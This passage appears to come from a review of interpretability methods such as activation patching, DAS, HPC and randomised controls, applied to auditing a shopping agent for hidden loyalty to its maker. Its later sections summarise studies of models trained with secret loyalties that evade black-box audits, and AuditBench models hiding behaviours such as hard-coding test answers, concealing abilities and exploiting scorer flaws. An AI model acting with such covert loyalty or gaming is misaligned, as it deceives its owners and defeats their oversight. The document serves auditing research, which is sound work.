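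HPC mostly fails on the fourth kind of pathway, which is the real test, and nobody yet has a dependable detector for it. HPC's AUC was 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. On GPT-2 it was 0.94 for the agreement task but 0.54, close to chance, for the gender task. A variant first moves each layer's activity to a surface fitted through similar natural activity, so that it can also correct unusual combinations. This raised the AUC to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but on gender the AUC was only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B.

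The benchmark also shows that DAS can rely heavily on a dormant pathway. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with pathways visible in single neurons, the planted units supplied more than half of the margin in 81–100% of its successes. On the agreement task, where the model's own signal is stronger, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training largely prevented this. On the gender task, the share of DAS successes that relied on the pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Even with the penalty, DAS still succeeded on 17–41% of prompts when it was barred from the part of the activation that carries the real signal, and at least 92% of those successes relied on planted units. An owner searching for a loyalty can therefore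 appear to find one that doesn't exist.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the four models without planted pathways. Among successful whole-state patches, ordinary DAS patches and patches along the average difference between two classes, at most 0.8% had an HPC above 1. In Pythia-6.9B, they prevented DAS from using its usual direction and the main axis along which activations vary. It still succeeded on 24–33% of prompts, and none of those 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The model probably spreads the real signal over more directions than the two they excluded.

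In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender had an HPC above 1 with the same restriction, all of them from patches at the final token. Liu and Chen call these successes only candidates, because later layers may compensate when neurons are held within their range, which makes HPC an imperfect estimate.

To interpret the low rates, they applied the same threshold to the models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. The low rates in unmodified models therefore indicate that the first kind of failure is unlikely for standard patches on these tasks, but they provide almost no evidence about the second.

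HPC detects almost no problems, while Tanyel and Ayvaz find inflated effects at nine tenths of locations. The two results are compatible because HPC covers only MLP neurons at the final position, and fixing the attention patterns removed 58% of the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured inside the network. At the readout, no MLP comes after the patch, so HPC has nothing to limit even when DAS triples the effect. A direction that passes one of these checks still needs to be tested with the other.

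HPC results can also vary between computers. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and HPC's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report only averages over many configurations.

### A network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions because it tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods make similar mistakes, since many produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

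The paper asks researchers to test the null hypothesis that their result could have come from random computation. They should apply the same method to $B$ networks that have the same architecture but random weights, and compare the scores:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, $p$ is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 random networks it can fall to 0.0099.

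The paper's three experiments used probes, which are simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised versions of the model. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. In the third experiment, probes estimated the location of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and only the final layers clearly did better than random layers placed on top of the same embeddings. A probe can beat guessing by using information that was already in the words, so beating guessing doesn't show that the model added that information.

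None of these experiments involved patching, but two others did. In one, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in GPT-2's randomised MLP that worked even better than the original. In the other, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) used DAS to look for the order of the names in IOI sentences. Ordinary DAS rotates the activation before swapping part of it. They replaced the rotation with a small invertible neural network, which can isolate information that the model does not store along straight directions. With this version, patches produced the intended answer 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. With ordinary DAS, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

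Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. A perfect score from a flexible method is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The randomised control reveals this problem, and in their IOI experiment it also showed that ordinary DAS was picking up something the model had learned. The whole-state comparison measures how much of a DAS effect at one location is excess, which the randomised control doesn't show.

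Passing the randomised control also doesn't make an explanation unique. If components A and B both copy the input into an OR gate, a circuit with either one alone is perfectly faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, since the two are the same size. A further intervention, switching A on while the input is off, can distinguish them. The model's output turns on, but the circuit with only B predicts that it stays off.

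### Plain numbers and judgement

The whole-state comparison at the readout needs the least judgement. Its reference is exact, and the user only has to check whether the confidence interval of the ratio lies above 1. Inside the network the ratio is still a plain number, but when the reference is close to zero, the user has to decide whether the model doesn't use the location or the reference left out a route through several words.

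HPC is also a single number, but Liu and Chen chose the threshold of 1 without tuning it. A low value is hard to interpret unless the user has planted pathways in the same model to see what HPC can detect there. A high value needs follow-up too, as the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B show.

The meaning of the randomised control's p-value depends on what the user randomises. Beating a fully random network is a very easy test for an agent, because such a network can't recommend anything. Randomising a single layer tests whether that layer's training matters, and shuffling the labels tests whether the method would find a pattern in anything. For patching, the user also has to choose a suitable score. A random network hardly distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one, so calculating the usual patching effect would mean dividing by a number close to zero. Sutter and colleagues avoided this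 by counting how often the patched model gave the intended answer.

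## Which choices can become software defaults

The developers of a patching library can't hand over an expert's judgement, but they can decide how much of it their users need. For each choice in an experiment, they have four options:

- fix the setting for everyone
- run several settings and report where the results disagree
- warn the user when a known sign of failure appears
- make the user state the question first, and derive the setting from the answer

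The argument for fixing a default setting assumes that experts agree on the right one, that the right one depends only on information available to the software, and that users read the output correctly. If all three assumptions are true, a newcomer who accepts the default gets a result as good as an expert's. If experts disagree, running several settings is better than silently picking one. If the right setting depends on what the user wants to know, the software has to prompt the user for it.

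| Choice | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metric, when the behaviour comes down to two tokens | Fix logit difference, and show both log probabilities | Experts mostly agree, and the log probabilities reveal general damage |
| Nodes or edges, and token positions, when testing a circuit | Fix them to match the circuit's specification | The software can read the specification |
| Averaging over prompts | Fix the ratio of averages, and plot every prompt | Any average can hide individual failures |
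| Replacement value | Run at least two | Experts disagree, and each value distorts in its own way |
| Direction | Run both | Each direction misses parts of some circuits |
| Which tokens to corrupt | Run each plausible choice | Different choices reveal different heads |
| Misaligned tokens, or a tiny gap between the clean and corrupted runs | Warn | The software can measure both |
| Possible backup components | Warn if a large direct effect comes with little damage | The two numbers together suggest compensation |
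| Learned directions | Warn if the effect exceeds that of whole-state patching | The excess may come from training |
| Difference between the prompts, and the reference set for a mean | Ask | They define the task |
| Granularity, and whether to ablate the circuit or its complement | Ask | They depend on the claim |

Running several settings soon takes a lot of computing time. *reward-lens* took about 30 minutes to sweep the 64 attention and MLP layers of an 8-billion-parameter model on one data-centre graphics card. At that speed, running noising, denoising and mean ablation on each of 200 pairs of texts would take 300 hours. Even with faster code, running all 384 combinations that Miller and colleagues counted would be impractical. A practical default would run a few contrasting settings on a small sample, then repeat only the sweeps whose results differ.

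The software should also report noising and denoising results separately. A component with a large effect in noising and none in denoising may be one input to an AND gate, and averaging the two scores would hide the difference.

### Where experts agree

Logit difference comes closest to satisfying the first premise. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it, and Zhang and Nanda showed which heads probability can miss. Nanda co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups. But the main reason to use the metric is that components' contributions add up in the logits, which follows from how a transformer works. Liu and Chen also use it, as do Tanyel and Ayvaz. The agreement doesn't extend to whole replies, for which there is no standard metric that software could make the default.

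Experts disagree about whether to replace activations with trained constants, means over ordinary text or activations from matched prompts, and each option suits some purpose. A developer who fixed one option in the software would be choosing that purpose for every user.

Libraries already differ in their default patching direction. The ready-made sweeps in TransformerLens paste clean activations into a corrupted run, which is denoising, while *reward-lens* defaults to the opposite, noising. Someone who ran both defaults on the same behaviour could get two different lists of important components and suspect a bug. The *reward-lens* paper explains the difference, but users can run the default without reading the explanation.

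### What the software can't see

The X-Proportion model is the clearest counterexample to the second premise. Whether one connection belongs to its circuit depends on what the user counts as part of the task, so no further information about the model would settle the question.

The software therefore has to get the missing information from the user. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers should state which variables they think the model contains and which interventions would define the causal relationships between them. It then uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which distinguishes observed associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, to find claims that go beyond their evidence. A library could do something similar on a small scale by prompting users to state what they hope to claim.

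| What the user wants to claim | What the software can set |
|---|---|
| The agent needs this component to make its recommendation | Noising or ablation, with a check for backups |
| Restoring this component is enough to bring the recommendation back | Denoising |
| This circuit produces the recommendation by itself | Ablation of everything outside the circuit |
| The agent uses this direction to represent who profits | A patch along the direction, compared with a whole-state patch |

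Running both directions is still useful, but which result counts as support depends on the stated claim. Stating the claim in advance also makes it harder to run four experiments and report only the most striking one.

The form can't check whether the prompts match what the user entered. The owner of the shopping agent could enter "who profits" as the only difference and then write two prompts that also differ in price. The software would patch between them without a warning.

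### Failures that software can detect

A program can detect some mistakes without knowing the user's purpose. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements that went wrong during research on refusal and moral judgement in language models. Each returned a plausible number instead of an error.

OLMo-3 normalises the output of its attention layers before adding it to the residual stream. A calculation of each head's contribution that skipped this step gave values about three times too large. Software can read the architecture from the model's files, so it can include this step as a fixed default.

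Another failure affected a test of whether a direction lies within a given subspace. The test compares the direction with random ones that vary in the same way as real activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variance, so the random directions nearly all lined up with it. The 95th percentile of their scores was 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3, so hardly any real direction could have stood out. A program can detect the dominant coordinate and rescale all the coordinates before running the test, as Reblitz-Richardson recommends.

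A warning that depends on a positive control, an example that ought to score high, is harder to automate. At the last token before OLMo-3's reply, directions extracted from moral content scored only 0.40 to 0.47 against the subspace of moral directions, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. A low score at that token therefore can't show that a concept is absent. The software could issue this warning only because the researcher had supplied directions known to be relevant. The owner of an agent with an unknown bias may have no such directions.

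The warning's first threshold had to be replaced. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many directions the activations vary in with the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. Ten equally important axes give a ratio of 10, and a single dominant axis gives a ratio close to 1. At first, any position with a ratio below 30 counted as unsuitable for the test. But 64 samples can't produce a ratio above 63, and with that few, a position in the text of the request scored between 22 and 29, which was higher than sampling alone would explain. The revised rule compares the ratio with reference values from the same data, including those of other positions in the same texts. That is a better model for a default than a fixed number, though the evidence comes from a single research programme,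 and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models.

### A threshold frozen too early

The developer of *reward-lens*, released in April 2026, tried to package a check for the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues had described. The library reaches an automatic verdict in four steps:

1. It runs the model on ordinary texts and records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each component's activations.
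2. It measures how far a patched activation $a$ lies from them with the Mahalanobis distance, $D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$, which counts a deviation as larger if the activations rarely vary in that direction. It flags the patch if $D$ is above 2.
3. It labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in reward between the two texts, and "harmless" otherwise.
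4. It subtracts the share of pernicious components from 1 to get a reliability score, and marks the run if the score is below 0.7.

A cutoff of 2 makes sense for one number, since about 95% of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. But the distance grows with the number of dimensions. For normally distributed activations with $k$ dimensions, the squared distance $D^2$ averages $k$. The two reward models in the paper have 4,096 dimensions, so a typical activation would have a distance of about 64, and a cutoff that flags 5% of activations would be about 65. Unless the code rescales the distance in a way the paper doesn't describe, a cutoff of 2 flags nearly every activation.

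If every patch is flagged, the label depends only on the size of the effect, so the reliability score falls as more components matter. Each model has 64 components to patch. A behaviour that genuinely depends on 20 of them scores 0.69 and gets a warning, while a single large but spurious effect gives a score of 0.98.

Distance is a poor guide to whether a patch used the model's own mechanism, so a better cutoff would not fix the main problem. In Liu and Chen's tests with planted pathways, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway. In a smaller synthetic network, the cutoff that caught 90% of the harmful cases also flagged 99.6% of cases where the unnatural part made no difference to later computation. Adding the size of the effect doesn't help to identify which successful patches used the model's own mechanism, since all of them changed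 the model's answer.

Liu and Chen published these results in September 2026, five months after the library was released. The library's developer had followed a reasonable reading of the research at the time and described the check as a partial mitigation. But the paper contains no experiment that tests the cutoffs of 2, 0.1 and 0.7. A user who sees "reliability: 0.98" has no way of knowing that, and the number looks as well supported as the patching effects printed next to it.

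Switching to Liu and Chen's HPC with its untuned threshold as a fixed default would repeat the mistake. A safer default would be to report the raw measurement and give a verdict only in cases the developers have tested. They could run these tests before each release by planting pathways.

### A computed reference

OwnEffect, the library that Tanyel and Ayvaz wrote for their three-step report, instead shows a learned patch's effect next to that of whole-state patching, without giving a verdict on the patch. Because the reference has a definite meaning, later research could show that users need additional checks but would not make the number itself wrong.

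The library can also test itself on the user's model. Replacing the activations at every position of a layer must have exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, so if OwnEffect finds a difference, something is wrong with the setup. Tanyel and Ayvaz also compared the library's results with their original measurements on GPT-2, and 104,400 effects agreed to within 0.00023 in log odds.

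OwnEffect automatically chooses which other part of the sentence to patch together with a word, a choice that looks like a matter of judgement. The library tries the word alone and then with each other part, and keeps the combination in which the word adds most. This takes 11 patches per training pair for a sentence divided into six parts.

The user still has to provide the prompt pairs, divide them into parts and choose two single-token answers. The library also supports only five model architectures. Tanyel and Ayvaz took their measurements on base models, whereas a personal agent has normally been trained further to follow instructions.

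### A benchmark as a fixed protocol

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues fixes many more choices than OwnEffect does. Its designers chose the questions in advance, so it can fix the metrics as well as the prompts. None of its tasks concerns whose interests an agent serves, and its corrupted prompts work only for the questions they were written for. An owner can still use it to check their code, and shouldn't trust that code on a new task if it can't recover a well-studied result on a standard one.

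Fixed metrics can also miss inflated effects. MIB scores most of its tests of learned directions by accuracy, the share of prompts on which the patched model gives the intended answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found an inflated DAS effect at 16,489 locations, but DAS had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching at only 8,800 of them. At the rest, comparing accuracies would not have clearly revealed the inflation.

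Developers who choose a default method because it ranks first on a benchmark also accept the score behind that ranking. In CausalGym, the method that appears to win depends on the score. DAS clearly leads when methods are ranked by the size of their effect, but the benchmark also reports a selectivity score, which subtracts a method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels. On selectivity, DAS beats whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

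### AI agents as experimenters

The third premise is that users will read the output correctly. AI agents may soon do much of the work, since they can write the prompts, run the patches and interpret the results. Several 2026 studies tested how well they do this, but the results don't show how well human newcomers would use the same tools.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, asked agents to work out what each component does in 84 small transformers whose circuits the researchers knew. For every component, the agents observed its activity, proposed a hypothesis, and designed and ran an intervention to test it. Two people then rated 17 of the test plans per model from 0 (tests nothing relevant) to 2 (fully tests the hypothesis).

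| Model | Average soundness of plans, out of 2 | Share of code runs without errors | Circuits whose task it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.71 | 62% | 25% |

The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but their plans were less reliable. One agent suggested that an MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned to patch the MLP at the spam words and ablate one neuron, but neither step would have tested whether the MLP combines information. With only 17 plans per model, small differences in the scores could be due to chance.

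These agents had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When the researchers gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, 31 of the same tasks without that sequence, it ran a causal intervention in only 15. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it guessed the task from examples without loading the model. Yet it identified the tasks as often as the fixed-sequence agent with the same underlying model, about 77% of the time. A user who checked only the answers couldn't have told which ones were based on an experiment.

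The agents also tried to describe a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The circuit has backup heads and components that look important but have little causal effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 8 of the 10 components correctly and GPT-5.4 described 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 7 wrong, often because it mistook a signal that only correlated with the answer for a cause. Gemini had done best at identifying tasks in the small transformers, so success there was a poor predictor of success in this more realistic case.

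Choosing the corrupted prompt is harder to leave to a default. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that writes its own prompt pairs for patching. They compared it with a single request to the same model that included precomputed results from ten randomly chosen corrupted prompts. On six published circuits, the agent showed no consistent advantage, although it used an average of 14 tool calls per component.

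The agent's prompts may still have been useful, and some were sensible. To find out whether a head in the IOI circuit follows the person who acts, for example, it wrote a sentence in which both people do something. The researchers scored only how well the final descriptions matched the published ones, so a good experiment didn't raise the score unless it improved the description. Claude could also list the IOI circuit's heads from memory. When the researchers mixed random noise into the experimental results, the agent's accuracy on IOI barely changed until noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so it was using the experiments to some extent. A new behaviour in a private model has no published circuit to remember, so scores on famous circuits probably overstate how well an agent would do on one.

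Newer models are already available and should make fewer coding errors, but the other weaknesses may not disappear as quickly. In September, *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agents on the related task of designing contrasting texts to find features in a model that correspond to given concepts. Different models led on each of its three measures. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools for looking inside models have brought no clear gains to agents that do interpretability research.

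Agents may be more useful as reviewers. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the evidence supported the claims. An AI reviewer that could run the code found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts identified, and 51 that they missed. It agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for a reviewer that couldn't run the code. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project was assessed by only one of them, so the human standard was uncertain.

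These results suggest that software and agents could make up for each other's gaps. An agent can propose contrasts that no library contains, and a library can record whether the agent ran an intervention. *reward-lens* already does part of this by returning different types of result for observed contributions and patching effects, so a program can tell them apart. The two measures can rank components very differently. In one of its two reward models, the rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 over three pairs of texts. A library that required a patching result before labelling a component as a cause would have caught the 16 tasks on which Claude Code ran no intervention. It would not catch a well-executed patch between two badly chosen prompts, so the owner or a second reviewer still has to read the prompts.

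## Checking an agent's loyalty with these tools

The owner of the shopping agent wants to know whom it serves, but an experiment needs a narrower question: does the agent's advice change with a third party's interest when the owner's own interest stays the same? Let $u$ stand for everything about two offers that matters to the agent's owner, such as price, quality and delivery time. If $LD$ is the agent's logit difference in favour of vendor B over vendor A, then

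$$\text{loyalty effect} = LD(u,\ \text{maker profits from B}) - LD(u,\ \text{maker profits from A})$$

An effect of zero means the maker's profit doesn't influence the choice between these two offers. A positive effect means the agent leans towards whichever vendor earns money for its maker. A negative effect means the agent leans away from that vendor, perhaps because it learned in training to avoid conflicts of interest. That bias could also cost the agent's owner money.

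Keeping $u$ fixed is the difficult part. If the maker's vendor works better with the agent, or shares purchase histories with the maker, then the vendor's parent company matters to the buyer too. The prompts should rule out such differences as far as possible.

### Two vendors and three contrasts

In this invented example, a company called Norvale made the agent, and the agent's owner gives it this prompt: "Alder charges 40 euros and Birch charges 42 euros. Both deliver on Friday and offer the same guarantee. Alder belongs to Tessel and Birch belongs to Norvale." The reply starts with "I would choose", and the owner compares the logits of the two vendors' names, each a single token. A positive difference favours Birch.

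| Prompt | Cheaper vendor | Norvale's vendor | Logit difference | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Alder | Birch | −0.5 | Alder |
| Vendor names swapped throughout | Birch | Alder | 1.5 | Birch |
| Parent companies swapped | Alder | Alder | −2.5 | Alder |
| Prices swapped | Birch | Birch | 3.5 | Birch |

Swapping the vendor names throughout the prompt relabels the two offers without changing them. Patching between these prompts traces how the agent ties a name to an offer and carries that name to the answer. If the agent had no preference between the names, the logit difference would go from −0.5 to 0.5. It goes to 1.5, so the agent slightly prefers the name "Birch". This contrast can't isolate the effect of who profits, because each name's price and parent company change together.

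Swapping the parent companies changes only who profits. The logit difference falls from −0.5 to −2.5, so the loyalty effect is 2.0 in favour of Norvale's vendor.

Swapping the prices changes what is best for the agent's owner. Any competent shopping agent should respond to this, so the swap is a useful positive control. It also provides a scale for other effects. Birch goes from 2 euros more expensive than Alder to 2 euros cheaper, and this 4-euro shift raises the logit difference by 4.0. If each euro has the same effect, belonging to Norvale rather than Tessel helps Birch as much as a price cut of 2 euros.

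### Choosing a metric and a direction

An owner who recorded only the final recommendation would miss this slant. The agent recommends Alder both in the original prompt and after the parent companies trade places, so Norvale's profit would seem to make no difference. At equal prices, the logit difference would be 1.5 when Norvale owns Birch and −0.5 when it owns Alder, so the agent would recommend Norvale's vendor both times.

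Comparing the two unpatched runs is enough to answer the loyalty question for this pair of prompts. Patching shows where in the network the difference arises. If the logit difference had been the same in both runs, there would have been no overall effect to trace.

Neither prompt is obviously the clean one, and backup components in a real agent could make the two patching directions give different results, so it is worth running both.

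Suppose the agent has one head that passes on the price comparison and another that passes on which vendor belongs to Norvale, and that their contributions add up. The owner pastes each head's activation from a swapped prompt into the original run. As before, the patching effect is the change the patch makes as a share of the total change between the two prompts.

| Source of the pasted activation | Total change between prompts | Change from price head | Effect of price head | Change from parent head | Effect of parent head |
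|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor names swapped | +2.0 | +4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Parent companies swapped | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Prices swapped | +4.0 | +4.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The parent head scores 1.0 when the owner swaps the parent companies and −1.0 when the owner swaps the vendor names. The patch lowers the logit difference by 2.0 in both cases, but the score divides this change by the total change, which has opposite signs in the two cases.

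An owner who used only the name swap could therefore conclude from the negative score that the parent head reduces the agent's preference for Norvale, when in fact this head creates it. The price head, with a score of 2.0, would seem to be responsible, but deleting it would leave an agent that ignores prices and always recommends Norvale's vendor.

### Why a positive result doesn't show disloyalty

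Even with the right contrast, a strong patching effect only locates the part of the network that handles the difference between the prompts. Any agent that understands the sentence about parent companies must represent that information somewhere. It may need the information to tell the user that its maker owns Birch, as an honest adviser should.

The effect on the recommendation is better evidence of a slant, but it can also have an innocent explanation. The agent may have learned that products from one company tend to work well together, and the prompt doesn't specify whether Alder and Birch are equally compatible with the agent. The owner can add a sentence saying that they are and see whether the effect shrinks. The owner can also replace the statement about ownership with one saying only that Norvale earns a commission on one vendor's sales. If the agent still leans towards that vendor,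 it is responding to its maker's income, since a commission isn't evidence of quality.

The owner should also repeat the parent swap with an unrelated company in place of Norvale. If the logit difference changes just as much, the agent is responding to something else in the sentence, such as which company comes first, and not to its maker in particular.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used controls of this kind on models they had made loyal to one politician. When an auditor who knew about the loyalty questioned the 7-billion-parameter model, it showed loyal behaviour in 18% of responses about that politician and 4–8% of responses about four others.

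The model before loyalty training is an equally important control. In a separate automated audit, Lamerton and Roger saw loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of conversations with their smallest trained model, but in 70% of conversations with the same model before the loyalty training. Without that comparison, the 40% would have looked like a successful detection. If the agent's maker has published an earlier version of the model, the owner can run the same prompts on it.

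### Why a null result doesn't show loyalty

A loyalty effect of zero applies only to the tested prompts. The example uses invented vendors to test whether the agent responds to a stated parent company. An agent that favours its maker's real brands because it recognises their names could still pass, since it would not recognise "Alder" or "Birch". The metric would also not detect a slant earlier in the reply.

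A loyalty that rarely shows up in conversations is also easy to miss. If a bias appears in 1% of shopping conversations, a test of 100 randomly chosen ones has a 37% chance of missing it. With 300, the chance is still about 5%.

A narrow loyalty can be hard to detect, as in the three models Lamerton and Roger studied, which have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model favours a particular politician only when a user holds extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. In new conversations that met this condition, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time, compared with at most 1% when another politician replaced the original one.

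The researchers then audited the models with five simple techniques, such as asking direct questions and supplying the opening words of a reply, and varied what the auditor knew in advance. Auditors who didn't know whom the model favoured found nothing, even when they knew what activated the loyalty. Those who knew which politician it favoured, but not what activated the loyalty, succeeded in 0–17% of attempts, depending on the technique and the model. Each rate comes from only 30 responses, so a 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

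The owner of the shopping agent has an obvious suspect, the agent's maker. An auditor would need 20,000 conversations to check 20 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination. Checking only the maker would take 1,000, but it would miss a loyalty to someone else, such as an advertiser.

Checking the training data worked better than questioning the models. Even when only about 3% of the data was planted to instill the loyalty, one of the three conversations an AI monitor rated most concerning was planted. But someone who has only the model's weights usually can't inspect its training data. Lamerton and Roger didn't test any method that looks inside the model.

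### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of auditing tools, does include such methods. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely admits to. The main set consists of modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model, then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The investigation succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct.

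The investigator could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. It investigated every model 16 times with each configuration.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
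| Forcing the first words of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering, one of five tools that work on the model's internals, changes the model's activations by adding a direction associated with honest answers. The investigator was less successful with it than with chat alone.

The internal tools helped only with some models. Among models that resisted questioning less strongly, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the hidden behaviour came from training on documents describing it. When the behaviour came from training on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Among models that resisted more strongly, the tools lowered the average success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The best black-box tools, which need no access to a model's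 internals, also helped most with models trained on documents.

One of the hidden behaviours, called Secret Loyalty, is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out. They also used it and five other behaviours to develop and tune the auditing tools, so results for Secret Loyalty may overstate how well the tools would find an unfamiliar loyalty.

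Another of the behaviours, subtle self-promotion, is closer to what the shopping agent's owner suspects. The investigator found it reliably through chat alone, because the models promoted themselves in ordinary replies. A bias that shows up in most shopping advice may be as easy to find, but one that depends on a particular kind of user or purchase is more like Secret Loyalty.

The success rates are generous because the investigator didn't have to say which of its ten guesses was right. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. An owner deciding whether to trust a single agent needs to know both which guess to believe and how often the investigator raises false alarms.

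AuditBench included no patching or ablation tool in its 13 configurations, so it provides only indirect evidence about how much those techniques would help. Steering also changes a model's activations, but it pushes them in a fixed direction rather than tracing a difference between two prompts.

### Why useful tools didn't always help

Some of the tools produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately but didn't improve the investigator's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

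First, the investigator often didn't use a tool enough. In two thirds of the investigations where it could have the model continue raw text but had to write the prompts itself, it never did so. The version with a helper model did much better because the helper automatically wrote many varied prompts.

Noisy results also distracted the investigator. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. After reading Petri's reports, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of these investigations it used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri.

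The last reason is that the investigator still has to interpret the evidence. Some models cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. For these models, one internal tool pointed to features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

Patching would probably run into all of these problems, because it requires even more of the investigator, who must first suspect a particular beneficiary and write prompts that change only that party's profit. The tools in AuditBench were meant to help with the earlier step of working out what to suspect. For example, none of the internal tools exposed a model that favours Anthropic's researchers. But when the investigator had models of this kind generate user messages, they invented users who said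 they worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator which users to compare.

### Tools that answer in words

Newer tools describe a model's behaviour or internal activity in ordinary language, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a replacement value or a patching direction. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small set of extra weights that makes a model report what it has learned. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of a base model to have known behaviours, then trained one adapter to make each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can then attach the adapter to other models fine-tuned from the same base.

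With this tool, AuditBench's investigator succeeded 59% of the time, and the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the earlier internal tools. But AuditBench's developers repaired faulty training data for some of their models and repeated their experiments. The investigator now succeeds 58.0% of the time with their best black-box tool, so the adapter's lead may be small.

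An adapter works much less well if the model used to train it already had the suspicious behaviour. When Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two behaviours, the share of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. For the shopping agent, someone could train an adapter on the base model if the agent's maker published it before adding the bias. An owner who has only the finished model would have to train the adapter on a model that is already biased.

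The reports can also be wrong or incomplete. In a test for models that hide their abilities, the adapter reported this behaviour in 33.0% of responses from models that did so, but also in 15.8% from comparable models that didn't. Another model had learned habits that exploit flaws in an automated scoring system. The adapter described 16 of 52 such habits but never mentioned their shared goal of a high score. A shopping agent's adapter might similarly report that the agent likes certain brands without revealing that they all belong to the agent's maker.

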